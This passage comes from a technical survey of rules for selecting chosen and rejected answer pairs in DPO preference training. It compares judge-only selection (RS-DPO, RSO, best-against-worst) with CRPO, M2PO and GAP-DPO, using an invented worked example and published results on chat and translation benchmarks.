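When τ is 1, the left-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer answer *i*, so a threshold η of 0.85 keeps the pairs on which the reward model predicts at least 85% agreement. The scores in the invented example are on a smaller scale and need a smaller τ. With τ at 0.2 and η at 0.85, the rule keeps the pairs (A, D), (B, D), (A, C) and (B, C). The last two are disagreement pairs by sequence log-probability. A judge-only rule can keep such pairs because it does not use log-probability.

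Khaki and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 10,300 prompts from a public dataset of helpfulness conversations. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench and, on 300 AlpacaEval questions, compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model.

| Selection rule | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Best against a random other answer | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
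| Best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The win rates have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so most of the differences between RS-DPO and best-against-worst could be chance. Another result in the paper suggests how large the noise is. The settings τ and η together set a single cut-off on the margin, τ·log(η/(1−η)). Lowering τ to 0.8 with η at 0.85 gives almost the same cut-off as the last row of the table and selects almost the same number of pairs (63,796), but the resulting model scored 77.3%, more than two points below the model in that row.

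The 79.7% result has a larger lead, but that lead did not carry over to a second dataset, WebGPT. There, with the same reward model, a threshold of 0.80 gave the worst of the three AlpacaEval results, 67.6%. A loose threshold lets in many more pairs, including some whose two responses differ little in quality. *Ada-RS* (2026) uses a related form of pairwise rejection sampling to teach a model when to reason at length. It generates half of the candidates for each prompt with extended reasoning on and half with it off.

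Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, select single answers first and pair them afterwards. Their method, RSO, aims to train on answers that the ideal policy would have written. Nobody can sample from that policy directly, but a standard statistical technique can imitate it: sample from the existing model, and accept each answer with a probability proportional to the ratio between the ideal policy's probability and the existing model's. This ratio is e^(*r*/β) divided by *Z(x)*. Dividing it by its highest value among the candidates removes *Z(x)* and gives the acceptance probability:

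$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

The model's own probability for the answer has again cancelled, because sampling has already taken it into account.

The procedure starts with 64 answers from the fine-tuned model. For each answer, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the answer if the number is below the acceptance probability. It removes accepted answers from the pool, recalculates the highest remaining reward, and repeats until it has eight. It then pairs the eight answers, and the reward model labels the better one in each pair. The program accepts every answer when β is very large and only the top answers when β is near zero. Liu and colleagues treat β as a measure of distrust in the reward model. Of the four values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 worked best.

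With β at 0.5, the first-round acceptance probabilities in the invented example are 100% for A, 82% for B, 41% for C and 25% for D. RSO is therefore most likely to pair A with B, the pair with the narrowest judge margin of all six. Best-against-worst selects A and D, which is the least likely pair containing A under RSO.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, T5-large, with the DPO loss on pairs from three sources. A much larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the outputs against reference texts. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate was 67.7% with existing human-labelled pairs, 69.0% with the model's own samples and 71.9% with RSO. On dialogue, the rates were 24.0%, 39.6% and 41.0%, so most of the gain there came from switching to the model's own samples. Human raters saw a bigger benefit from RSO. When asked to pick the best of the three systems, they chose RSO for 48% of the summaries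 and 31% of the dialogues, more often than either alternative.

These two studies compare judge-only rules with each other or with other sources of data, but they don't test whether adding the policy's probabilities would help. Cui and colleagues tested this in translation and report that their combined rule beat both RS-DPO and RSO.

### When the worst answer is too bad

Best-against-worst and RSO imply opposite views of what a rejected answer should look like. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with ArmoRM as the reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. It measured performance by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

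The first experiment gave best-against-worst selection more candidates to choose from. A larger sample should contain a higher-scoring best answer and a lower-scoring worst one, which widens the gap between their judge scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The other models' win rates also fluctuated or eventually declined.

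To find out why, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each prompt and calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of their rewards. They then picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ−2σ, μ−σ, μ, μ+σ and μ+2σ. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, which produced 84 models.

The best chosen answers were the maximum and the one at μ+2σ. The best rejected answer was usually the one at μ−2σ, and the minimum did clearly worse. A follow-up with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 23.8% before preference training, shows the pattern:

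| Rejected answer | Win rate, chosen answer at the maximum | Win rate, chosen answer at μ+2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ−2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ−σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ+σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ+2σ | 28.4% | – |

A narrow margin works badly, as the last two rows show, and so does the widest one. Between those extremes, the choice of margin matters less than the paper's emphasis on μ−2σ suggests. When the highest-scoring answer was the chosen one, using an average-scoring answer as the rejected one gave a result within a point of the best option.

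Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of the minimum to overfitting. Pairing the maximum with the minimum gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pairs they tracked, but produced worse models. They argue theoretically that the judge margin grows with the number of samples until the loss saturates and provides little signal. This explanation is incomplete because the judge's scores don't appear in the DPO loss. It holds only if pairs with a very wide judge margin are also easy for the policy to separate. That seems likely, since the worst of several hundred answers may be garbled or badly off-topic, but the study didn't measure the policy's probabilities.

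Their remedy needs no probabilities either. They use the best of all *n* samples as the chosen answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ−2σ. If rewards follow a normal distribution, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but according to the table this should reduce performance only slightly. With this rule, performance rose as *n* went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A second reward model gave similar results.

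The extra samples improve the result little for the computation they take. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with the 48.2% Meng and colleagues had reported for DPO with five. The finding matters more as a warning against equating a wide judge margin with a useful pair. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest may well change the model most, as the cancellation argument predicts, but that change isn't the most useful one.

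### Two recipes from 2026

Developers who sample only four or five candidates rarely get such extreme answers, and recent technical reports still pair the best answer with the worst at that scale. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum best score and a minimum judge margin. When scores tie, it picks one chosen answer at random from those with the top score, and up to two rejected answers from those with the bottom score. The instructions tell the judge not to penalise differences in reasoning length. The recipe produced 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter one, each set from that model's own answers.

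Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, had a more specific problem. After supervised fine-tuning, their 8-billion-parameter model left out its reasoning in 64.5% of its answers. They sampled four answers to each of 60,850 prompts and ranked them by a composite score:

| Component | Source | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0 |
| Completeness of the answer | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0 |
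| Completeness of the reasoning | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.0 |
| Whether the reasoning is in Cantonese | Language classifier | 2.0 |
| Length of the answer | Character count (logarithm) | 1.5 |
| Length of the reasoning | Character count (logarithm) | 0.8 |

The highest-scoring eligible answer became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the rest became the rejected one. An answer was ineligible if its reasoning was not in Cantonese, or if it had no reasoning and a low overall score. The chosen answer also had to be longer than the rejected one, and the composite scores had to differ by at least 1.0. About a fifth of the prompts yielded a pair for the 8-billion-parameter model. The team left out log-probability but still had to weigh unlike quantities against one another, since the composite has six weights.

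Training on these pairs restored the reasoning and raised the model's benchmark average from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost in fine-tuning. But it also made the models write too much. The benchmark's instructions were to give only the letter of the correct option, and the share of answers that complied fell from 70% to 10%. Cheng and colleagues blame the selection rule, which relied only on the judge's score, rewarded length and gave no credit for following instructions.

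Another drawback is that the difference between the two answers in a pair can be very easy to learn. In 88% of the 8-billion-parameter model's pairs, one answer had reasoning and the other had none. By step 100 of 724, the model gave the chosen answer the higher implicit reward in 98.5% of held-out pairs. It learned almost nothing from most of the remaining steps, because the DPO loss has very small gradients on pairs that a model already separates widely. The composite scores correctly identified the better answers but did not measure how quickly the model would learn to distinguish them from the rejected ones.

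## The case for choosing pairs on which judge and model disagree

Much of the training on CantoneseLLM v2's pairs was wasted because the model already separated the two answers. Unlike a judge's scores, the policy's log-probabilities can reveal this before training starts, by showing whether the policy and the judge rank each pair the same way. Some researchers look for pairs on which the two disagree, since these are where the policy has something to correct.

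Confidence-Reward driven Preference Optimization (CRPO), which Cui and colleagues developed for machine translation, applies this idea directly. They argue that a pair is worth training on if the policy's loss on it is high, because the policy has not yet learned it, or if training would change the loss a lot. They derive a formula for scoring pairs from each criterion.

### CR+, a score based on the change in loss

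Cui and colleagues measure the effect of training by how much it widens the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities (the chosen answer's minus the rejected answer's). The model before training is the reference model. The model after training doesn't exist yet, so they need an assumption about it. If it is the ideal policy from the DPO derivation, the reference model's probabilities cancel and only the judge margin divided by β remains. Cui and colleagues assume instead that the trained model's probabilities depend only on the judge's scores:

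$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_r(x)}\,e^{K R(x,y)}$$

Here *R* is the judge's score, *K* is a constant that expresses how far to trust the judge, and *Z_r* makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal DPO policy has the same form with one extra factor, the reference model's probability. Without that factor, the gap after training is *K* times the judge margin, and subtracting the gap before training leaves the reference model's log-probabilities in the result. This is the score CR+:

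$$\text{CR+} = K\,\big[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big] + \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

CR+ is *K* times the judge margin, plus the rejected answer's sequence log-probability minus the chosen answer's. It is high when the judge's scores for the two answers are far apart and the policy currently assigns the worse answer a higher probability.

In the invented example, the judge scores candidate A 0.45 above candidate C, but A's log-probability is 24 below C's. With *K* at 50, the assumed trained model puts A ahead by 22.5, so A's log-probability has to rise by 46.5 relative to C's. An ideal DPO run with β at 0.1 would raise it by only 4.5. CR+ therefore measures how far the policy's probabilities for a pair would have to move to match the judge's scores, which can be much further than training will move them.

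### Should the reference model drop out?

The main reason to accept the assumption is that people use the trained policy without the reference model. Cui and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues here, who objected that DPO optimizes a ratio to the reference model even though text generation depends on the policy's own probabilities.

The assumed distribution also has a theoretical basis. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that it is the exact solution to a different training goal, maximizing the average reward plus a bonus for entropy (spreading probability over many answers), with no penalty for moving away from a reference model. *K* is one divided by the weight of the bonus. SimPO's loss follows from this goal much as DPO's follows from its own, although SimPO also divides by length and adds a target margin.

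The main reason to reject the assumption is that Cui and colleagues train with DPO, which does have a reference model. CR+ gives its highest scores to changes that DPO may never complete. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest.

A model that followed the assumed distribution exactly would also be useless for translation, because it would almost always produce gibberish. If judge scores run from 0 to 1 and *K* is 50, the best text is at most e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as probable as the worst. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹³⁵ texts of 30 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Even if each of these scored zero, together they would have almost all the probability. The ideal DPO policy avoids this because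 it multiplies by the reference model's probability, which is tiny for gibberish. CR+ avoids it only because it compares answers that the policy wrote.

Çağatan and Akgün's experiments also suggest caution. They used reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, averaged per token, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to improve on its starting point at either learning rate they tried. With a reference-model penalty instead, it trained stably at a higher learning rate. The smallest model improved at a low learning rate, but about as much as it did without the entropy bonus. Each setting had only one run, and CRPO uses the distribution to rank pairs, not as a training goal, so these failures don't carry over directly to CRPO.

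Cui and colleagues also trained on CRPO's pairs with CPO (contrastive preference optimization), whose loss leaves out the reference model. If CR+ worked because its assumption was accurate, CPO should have suited these pairs better than DPO did, but it scored slightly lower on all four of their metrics. CR+ is easier to defend as a rule of thumb for finding pairs with room for improvement than as a prediction of what training will do.

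### CR×, a score based on the current loss

The second score starts from the loss on each pair before training. DPO's loss is no help because it is log 2 for every pair at that point, so Cui and colleagues use the preference part of CPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

This loss is high when the rejected answer is more probable than the chosen one. As with DPO's loss, the size of the judge margin has no effect on it. Cui and colleagues object that a reward model makes mistakes, especially when two scores are close, and that there is little point in forcing apart two answers of nearly equal quality. They therefore multiply the log-probability difference by the judge margin:

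$$\text{CR×} = \big[R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big]\cdot\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The multiplication is a design choice and does not follow from the loss. The square of the judge margin, for example, would also meet both objections.

CR× does not need *K*, because if the judge scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every CR× value would be 100 times as large and the ranking of pairs would stay the same. CR× is also negative whenever the policy already ranks the pair correctly, while CR+ can be high for such a pair if the judge margin is large enough.

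### From 64 candidates to one pair

CRPO samples 64 translations of each source sentence from the policy. The judge scores them all, and the highest-scoring translation becomes the chosen answer. A filter removes every candidate that is clearly less probable than the chosen one. The remaining candidate with the highest CR+ or CR× becomes the rejected answer. If the chosen answer is also the most probable by a clear margin, the sentence yields no pair.

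In the invented example, A has the highest judge score and becomes the chosen answer. The table shows the three possible rejected answers, with *K* at 50:

| Rejected answer | Judge margin | Log-probability, rejected minus chosen | CR+ | CR× | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.10 | +18 | 23.0 | 1.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | +24 | 46.5 | 10.8 | Yes |
| D | 0.70 | −18 | 17.0 | −12.6 | No |

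Both scores pick A and C, while best-against-worst selection would pick A and D. Cui and colleagues describe the filter as removing pairs with negative scores, but their printed algorithm compares probabilities. The difference matters for CR+ because the pair A and D scores 17, and only the comparison of probabilities removes it.

The filter may affect the choice as much as the scores do. Without it, CR+ would switch from C to D once *K* exceeded 168. The filter excludes D whatever the value of *K*, and C beats B at any positive value. *K* matters only if one of the remaining candidates has a lower judge score and another has a higher probability. Cui and colleagues set *K* so that the two terms contribute about equally, and for A and C they contribute 22.5 and 24.

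The policy's probabilities do not affect which answer is chosen. CRPO differs from best-against-worst selection only in which answer it rejects and which sentences it skips.

CRPO keeps only the top-scoring pair for each sentence and discards others that may be nearly as good. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest keeping every pair above a threshold instead.

### Results on ten translation directions

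Cui and colleagues tested CRPO on ALMA-7B, a large language model adapted for translation, and NLLB-1.3B, a dedicated translation model that covers about 200 languages. The ten translation directions ran both ways between English and Chinese, German, Czech, Icelandic and Russian. Training used 24,314 source sentences. The reported total of 784,640 candidates is exactly 64 for each of the 12,260 sentences in the Chinese and German directions, so it probably leaves out the other six directions.

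The judge's score was the average of two automatic metrics, XCOMET-XL and KIWI-XL. Training used DPO with β = 0.1 and an extra term that trained the model to imitate the chosen answer. The test set had 17,471 sentences. Besides the two judge metrics, Cui and colleagues evaluated the models with COMET-22 and KIWI-22, which they had not used to select pairs.

The results for ALMA-7B are averages over the ten directions. CRPO+ and CRPO× are the versions that use CR+ and CR×.

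| Training data | KIWI-22 | COMET-22 | XCOMET-XL (judge) | KIWI-XL (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.8140 | 0.8559 | 0.9203 | 0.7306 |
| Best candidate only, by imitation | 0.8149 | 0.8563 | 0.9243 | 0.7338 |
| RS-DPO, stricter threshold | 0.8140 | 0.8553 | 0.9205 | 0.7311 |
| RSO | 0.8197 | 0.8598 | 0.9277 | 0.7403 |
| Best against worst | 0.8194 | 0.8594 | 0.9251 | 0.7387 |
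| CR+ with *K* = 0 | 0.8178 | 0.8592 | 0.9265 | 0.7371 |
| Most against least probable | 0.8081 | 0.8508 | 0.9137 | 0.7184 |
| CRPO× | 0.8217 | 0.8612 | 0.9307 | 0.7451 |
| CRPO+ | 0.8218 | 0.8618 | 0.9311 | 0.7462 |

CRPO+ had the best average on every metric, and CRPO× was close behind. RS-DPO barely changed the starting model, but the comparison may not have been fair. RS-DPO kept only pairs whose judge scores differed by at least a set threshold, which ranged from 0.5 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the looser setting, it kept about three pairs per sentence for English to Chinese, but it found pairs for only 20% of the English-to-German sentences.

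CRPO+ had a larger lead over RSO when translating out of English (0.0033 on KIWI-22) than into English (0.0010). Cui and colleagues also tried adding GPT-4 and human translations to the candidates, which changed the average scores by no more than 0.0014.

CRPO+ raised NLLB-1.3B's KIWI-22 score from 0.8009 to 0.8149, but RSO raised it nearly as high, to 0.8142. Training the model to imitate the best candidate, without any rejected answer, lowered the score to 0.7890.

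Cui and colleagues also plotted the judge's score against log-probability for all of ALMA-7B's candidates, and found that higher-scoring translations tended to be more probable. The plot pools many source sentences, so the pattern may arise partly because easy sentences have translations that are both good and probable. But a second plot, of the differences within pairs, shows that pairs with close judge scores tended to have close log-probabilities, which suggests that the pattern also holds among translations of the same sentence.

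This helps explain why judge-only rules mostly select pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. In RS-DPO's selected data, the chosen answers tended to be more probable than the rejected ones, and Cui and colleagues report a similar problem with RSO. CRPO's rejected answers were generally more probable than those of RS-DPO or RSO, as we would expect from its filter.

### What the log-probability adds

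The table includes three tests of what each signal contributes. Best-against-worst selection uses only the judge and scored 0.8194 on KIWI-22. Setting *K* to 0, which keeps the judge's choice of the preferred answer but rejects the most probable candidate, scored 0.8178. The last test paired the most and least probable candidates and used the judge only to decide which was better. It scored 0.8081, below the starting model's 0.8140.

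The last rule can do harm. In the invented example, it would pair C with D and make C the chosen answer, which would train the policy towards a mediocre answer that it already writes often. Low probability is also a poor reason to select an answer as the rejected one, since the policy already rarely writes it.

CRPO+ beat all three rules on every metric, so the two signals together did better than either alone. But its lead over the judge-only rule was just 0.0024 on KIWI-22, where the judge alone accounted for 0.0054 of CRPO+'s 0.0078 improvement, or about 70%. On COMET-22, the judge alone accounted for about 60%.

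*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) can help us judge whether people would notice such a gain. It compared metric scores with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. On its 0-to-100 scale, the lead is 0.24 points. When two systems differed by that much on KIWI-22, people agreed with the metric about which was better roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For CRPO+'s total improvement of 0.78 points over the starting model, the agreement would be between 85% and 90%. These rates are a rough guide, and an average over ten directions may be more reliable than the typical comparison in the paper's data. Still, the evidence that CRPO improved the model is much stronger than the evidence that log-probability was responsible.

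The published version of the CRPO paper compares CRPO with RSO, RS-DPO and a ready-made dataset by repeatedly resampling the test sentences. All the differences were significant at the 5% level. (The paper gives this level as 0.005, apparently a misprint, since some of its p-values are as high as 0.035.) But the paper reports no such test against best-against-worst selection, the comparison that matters most here. Resampling test sentences also can't show how much the results would vary between training runs with different random seeds.

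With so many test sentences, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. For NLLB-1.3B, CRPO+ beat RSO on COMET-22 by 0.0003, or 0.03 points on the 0-to-100 scale, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that people agree with the metric only half the time when the difference is this small.

CRPO's lead over the judge-only rule may have another explanation. *Finding the Sweet Spot* showed that pairing the best answer with the worst works less well when there are many candidates, probably because the worst answer is too bad to be useful. Cui and colleagues' judge-only rule may have this problem, since it chooses from 64 candidates. CRPO's filter removes improbable candidates, which are often the worst ones, so some of its gain may come from avoiding very bad rejected answers rather than from finding disagreement.

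RSO gives some evidence against this explanation, since it also tends to avoid the lowest-scoring candidates but scored only 0.0003 higher than best-against-worst on KIWI-22. However, RSO can produce pairs with very narrow judge margins, which may have cancelled out the benefit. Cui and colleagues did not try pairing the best candidate with the worst of five, or with the lowest-scoring candidate that passes CRPO's filter, either of which would test the explanation more directly.

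### Overlap between the judge and the evaluation metrics

Two of the four metrics in the table were also the judge. CRPO+ led the judge-only rule by 0.0060 and 0.0075 on these two, and by 0.0024 on each of the others. The model seems to have learned to raise the judge's scores in ways that raise other metrics less, but the metrics also have different scales. Kocmi and colleagues found that a difference of 0.24 points on KIWI-22 gives 65% agreement, while the same agreement takes 0.56 points on XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of the judge metrics. The lead of 0.0060, or 0.60 points, on XCOMET-XL is therefore roughly in line with the lead on KIWI-22. Kocmi and colleagues give no such figure for KIWI-XL, the other judge metric.

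A more serious concern is that all four metrics belong to the COMET family and were trained similarly. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, use the term "metric interference" for using the same or related metrics both to shape a system and to evaluate it. In one English-to-Chinese experiment, they used COMET-22 to pick the best of 20 translations of each sentence. The COMET-22 score rose by 1.2 points, but chrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with a human translation, fell by 3.5. Selecting with one metric also inflated the scores of others that correlate with it, so a related metric isn't an independent check.

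Pombal and colleagues classify preference training as indirect interference, because the metric influences the model's weights instead of picking its outputs. They expect its effects to be weaker. When they used metrics to filter ordinary training data, most other measures improved too, including overlap with human translations. They didn't run the same test on preference training.

Cui and colleagues knew of this problem and also evaluated their models with BLEURT-20, a metric from outside the COMET family. On ALMA-7B, CRPO+ scored 0.7497 and RSO 0.7451. The best rival method scored 0.7463. It had used BLEURT-20 to select its pairs, so any benefit from selecting and evaluating with the same metric should have gone to it rather than to CRPO. This makes it less likely that CRPO's advantage comes only from the COMET metrics.

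The BLEURT comparison does not rule out interference, because Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT scores for individual translations. It also omits the judge-only rule, so it provides no evidence about the value of log-probability. Human ratings could settle both questions, but Cui and colleagues collected none. Human reference translations scored lower than the starting model's output on their metrics (0.8098 versus 0.8140 on KIWI-22), which is a reason to be careful about small gains at the top of the scale.

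### Adding log-probability instead of subtracting it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) combine the same two signals in the opposite way in *M2PO*, another translation method. They tested two automatic metrics on a benchmark of translations that read well but leave out or invent content, and both metrics often gave these translations high scores. A translation model's per-token log-probability was more consistent, rising steadily with the share of the source content that a translation preserved. They therefore treat low probability as a sign that something may be wrong with a translation, while CR+ counts low probability in the chosen answer as a reason to train on it.

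Their method ranks candidates by a weighted average:

$$s(y) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat r_{\text{judge}}(y) + \alpha\,\hat r_{\text{model}}(y)$$

The two terms are the judge's score and the per-token log-probability. The method puts them on the same scale by standardising each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates for a sentence. The weight α rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, so the ranking depends increasingly on the policy. The method then pairs the first candidate with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

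In the invented example, the ranking at the start is A, B, C, D, which gives the pairs A–D and B–C. If the log-probabilities stayed the same, the ranking at the end would be C, B, A, D. The pairs would then be C–D and B–A, and the policy would learn to prefer B to A even though the judge scores A higher. CRPO would train it to prefer A to C.

When Wang and colleagues removed log-probability from the ranking, their measure of preserved content fell from 97.87 to 97.06 and XCOMET fell from 89.67 to 89.24. They did not compare their method with CRPO, and the two studies used different models, judges and candidates, so the results can't show which approach is better.

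The findings don't necessarily conflict, because the two methods use probability for different purposes. CRPO keeps the judge's ranking and uses probability to find bad answers that the policy is likely to write, while Wang and colleagues use probability to correct the ranking. A low score on a probable answer may usually reflect a real mistake, while a high score on an improbable answer may sometimes be the judge's error. CRPO has no protection against such errors when it picks the chosen answer, because it takes the highest-scoring of 64 candidates however improbable that answer is. The more candidates there are, the more likely the top score is to be partly a mistake.

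## Weighting the judge's margin by the model's error

CRPO uses the raw gap between two sequence log-probabilities, which can be very large for long answers. GAP-DPO (Geometry-Aligned Preference DPO), which Jin and colleagues developed for personalised writing, limits the policy's influence by multiplying the judge margin by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is high when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and low when it ranks it correctly.

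Personalised writing is meant to produce the text that a particular user would have written. Developers rarely have users' comparisons of answers, so some methods build preference pairs from the model's implicit rewards alone. Jin and colleagues argue that this can improve the DPO loss while making the text less like the user's, a problem they call personalization divergence. They try to avoid it by selecting the pairs on which a DPO step should raise the average judge score most.

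### From one training step to a selection rule

A gradient is the direction in which to change a model's parameters so that some quantity rises fastest. Let *g_w* be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and *g_l* that of the rejected answer's. One DPO step on the pair moves the parameters in the direction

$$d = \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(g_w - g_l), \qquad z = \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)$$

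As before, ρ_θ is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, so *z* is the model margin on implicit reward. The factor σ(−*z*) is the gate, and standard DPO already weights every pair by it during training.

The same two answers give a rough estimate of the direction that would raise the average judge score, *f*:

$$\nabla f \approx \rho_w R_w\, g_w + \rho_l R_l\, g_l$$

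Here *R_w* and *R_l* are the judge's scores, and ρ_w and ρ_l are the two probability ratios. The ratios are importance weights that correct for sampling the candidates from the reference model rather than the current policy.

For a small step, the change in the average score is proportional to the inner product of the two directions, which is positive if they point broadly the same way:

$$\delta f = \beta\,\sigma(-z)\Big[\rho_w R_w\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big) + \rho_l R_l\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)\Big]$$

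Computing this exactly would take a separate gradient for every candidate, which is too expensive for a large model. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that the two gradients are nearly orthogonal (their inner product is about zero), that both have about the same squared length *C*, and that both importance weights are close to 1. This leaves

$$\delta f \approx C\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(R_w - R_l)$$

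Since *C* and β are the same for every pair, only the gate and the judge margin affect the ranking. Jin and colleagues call the product of the gate and the margin the error-gated utility gap, and GAP-DPO selects the pair with the highest value. Before preference training, when every *z* is 0, the ranking depends only on the judge margin, a criterion they call the utility gap. This criterion always selects the best and worst candidates, so it is equivalent to the familiar best-against-worst rule.

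### How well the approximations hold

Jin and colleagues cite two papers for their assumptions about gradients, but these offer limited support. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) assume that gradients are nearly orthogonal and equal in length mainly for simplicity, and their assumptions concern a model's raw output scores, not its log-probabilities. They point out that two random directions in a model with very many parameters are almost always close to orthogonal, but the gradients for two answers to the same prompt are not random directions.

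Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that the gradients of chosen and rejected answers can be strongly aligned. They trained GPT-2 on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they labelled a text's sentiment as positive or negative. The two gradients became more similar as the identical ending grew longer. They also report that the rejected answer's gradient is often larger.

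The two assumptions are not equally important. If the gradients have equal length and the importance weights are 1, the full expression becomes the gate times β times (*R_w* − *R_l*)(*C* − ⟨*g_w*, *g_l*⟩). The last bracket can't be negative, so overlap between the gradients can shrink a helpful pair's benefit but never make the pair harmful. The simplified formula ignores this overlap and therefore overrates pairs of similar answers. If the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.8, it overstates the improvement fivefold.

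The estimated effect of training on a pair can change sign when the two answers' gradients have unequal lengths. In the invented example, the judge gives A 0.90 and C 0.45. If the gradients are orthogonal and C's has more than twice the squared length of A's, the estimated effect is negative. Adding 10 to all the judge's scores would lower that threshold from 2 to about 1.04, even though it could not change which policy is best. An estimate from two answers is therefore crude even before the simplifications. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that it becomes biased when the answers are chosen by a rule rather than drawn at random.

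The assumption about importance weights creates a different problem, because the gate depends on the same ratios. If both weights are within 10% of 1 and β is 1, *z* lies between about −0.2 and 0.2, and the gate lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The gate then barely affects which pair is selected. It can make a large difference only when the weights are far from 1, where the derivation doesn't justify dropping them.

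### What the gate favours

Jin and colleagues describe the gate in two incompatible ways. They first write that it "emphasizes confident preferences" and gives less weight to ambiguous pairs. After the final formula, they write that it emphasises pairs the model is uncertain about or gets wrong and suppresses those it already ranks confidently.

The formula supports the second description. The gate is close to 1 when *z* is very negative, one half when *z* is 0, and close to 0 when *z* is very positive. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the slope of this weight and shows that the weight falls continuously as the margin grows. The gate has no peak near the decision boundary, where *z* is about 0, although Jin and colleagues also describe learning as concentrated there. A pair the model ranks badly wrong gets nearly twice the weight of one on which it is undecided.

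The table applies the rule to the invented example with β at 1:

| Chosen and rejected | Judge margin | *z* | Gate | Gate × judge margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.45 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.329 |
| A and D | 0.70 | +1 | 0.269 | 0.188 |
| B and C | 0.35 | +1 | 0.269 | 0.094 |
| A and B | 0.10 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.088 |
| C and D | 0.25 | +2 | 0.119 | 0.030 |
| B and D | 0.60 | +3 | 0.047 | 0.028 |

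GAP-DPO selects A and C, as CRPO does, but would select A and D if all four implicit rewards were zero. B and D have the second-widest judge margin but come last, because the model already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. The model has A and B further out of order than A and C, but they still lose to A and C because their judge scores are close and the gate can at most double a pair's weight relative to a pair with equal implicit rewards.

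However, these importance weights are not close to 1. With β at 1, A's implicit reward of −1 means that A is 0.37 times as probable as before, while B is 2.7 times as probable. With the weights back in the formula, the value for A and C falls to −0.087, and B and C have the highest value, 0.464. So the derivation doesn't justify preferring A and C here. The rule may still be a sensible heuristic, since it favors pairs that the judge clearly separates and the model ranks wrongly.

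The source of the gate's values is also unclear. GAP-DPO selects pairs once, before preference training, and the paper attributes *z* to a "past or auxiliary model" without identifying it. That model can't be the starting policy, because comparing the policy with itself would make every *z* 0 and the gated and ungated rules identical. An appendix defines *z* as the difference between two sequence log-probabilities, without the reference model. In the example, this definition would make the gate almost exactly 1 for A and C and about 15 billionths for A and D, so the gate would in effect discard every pair that the policy ranks correctly.

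### Results on four writing tasks

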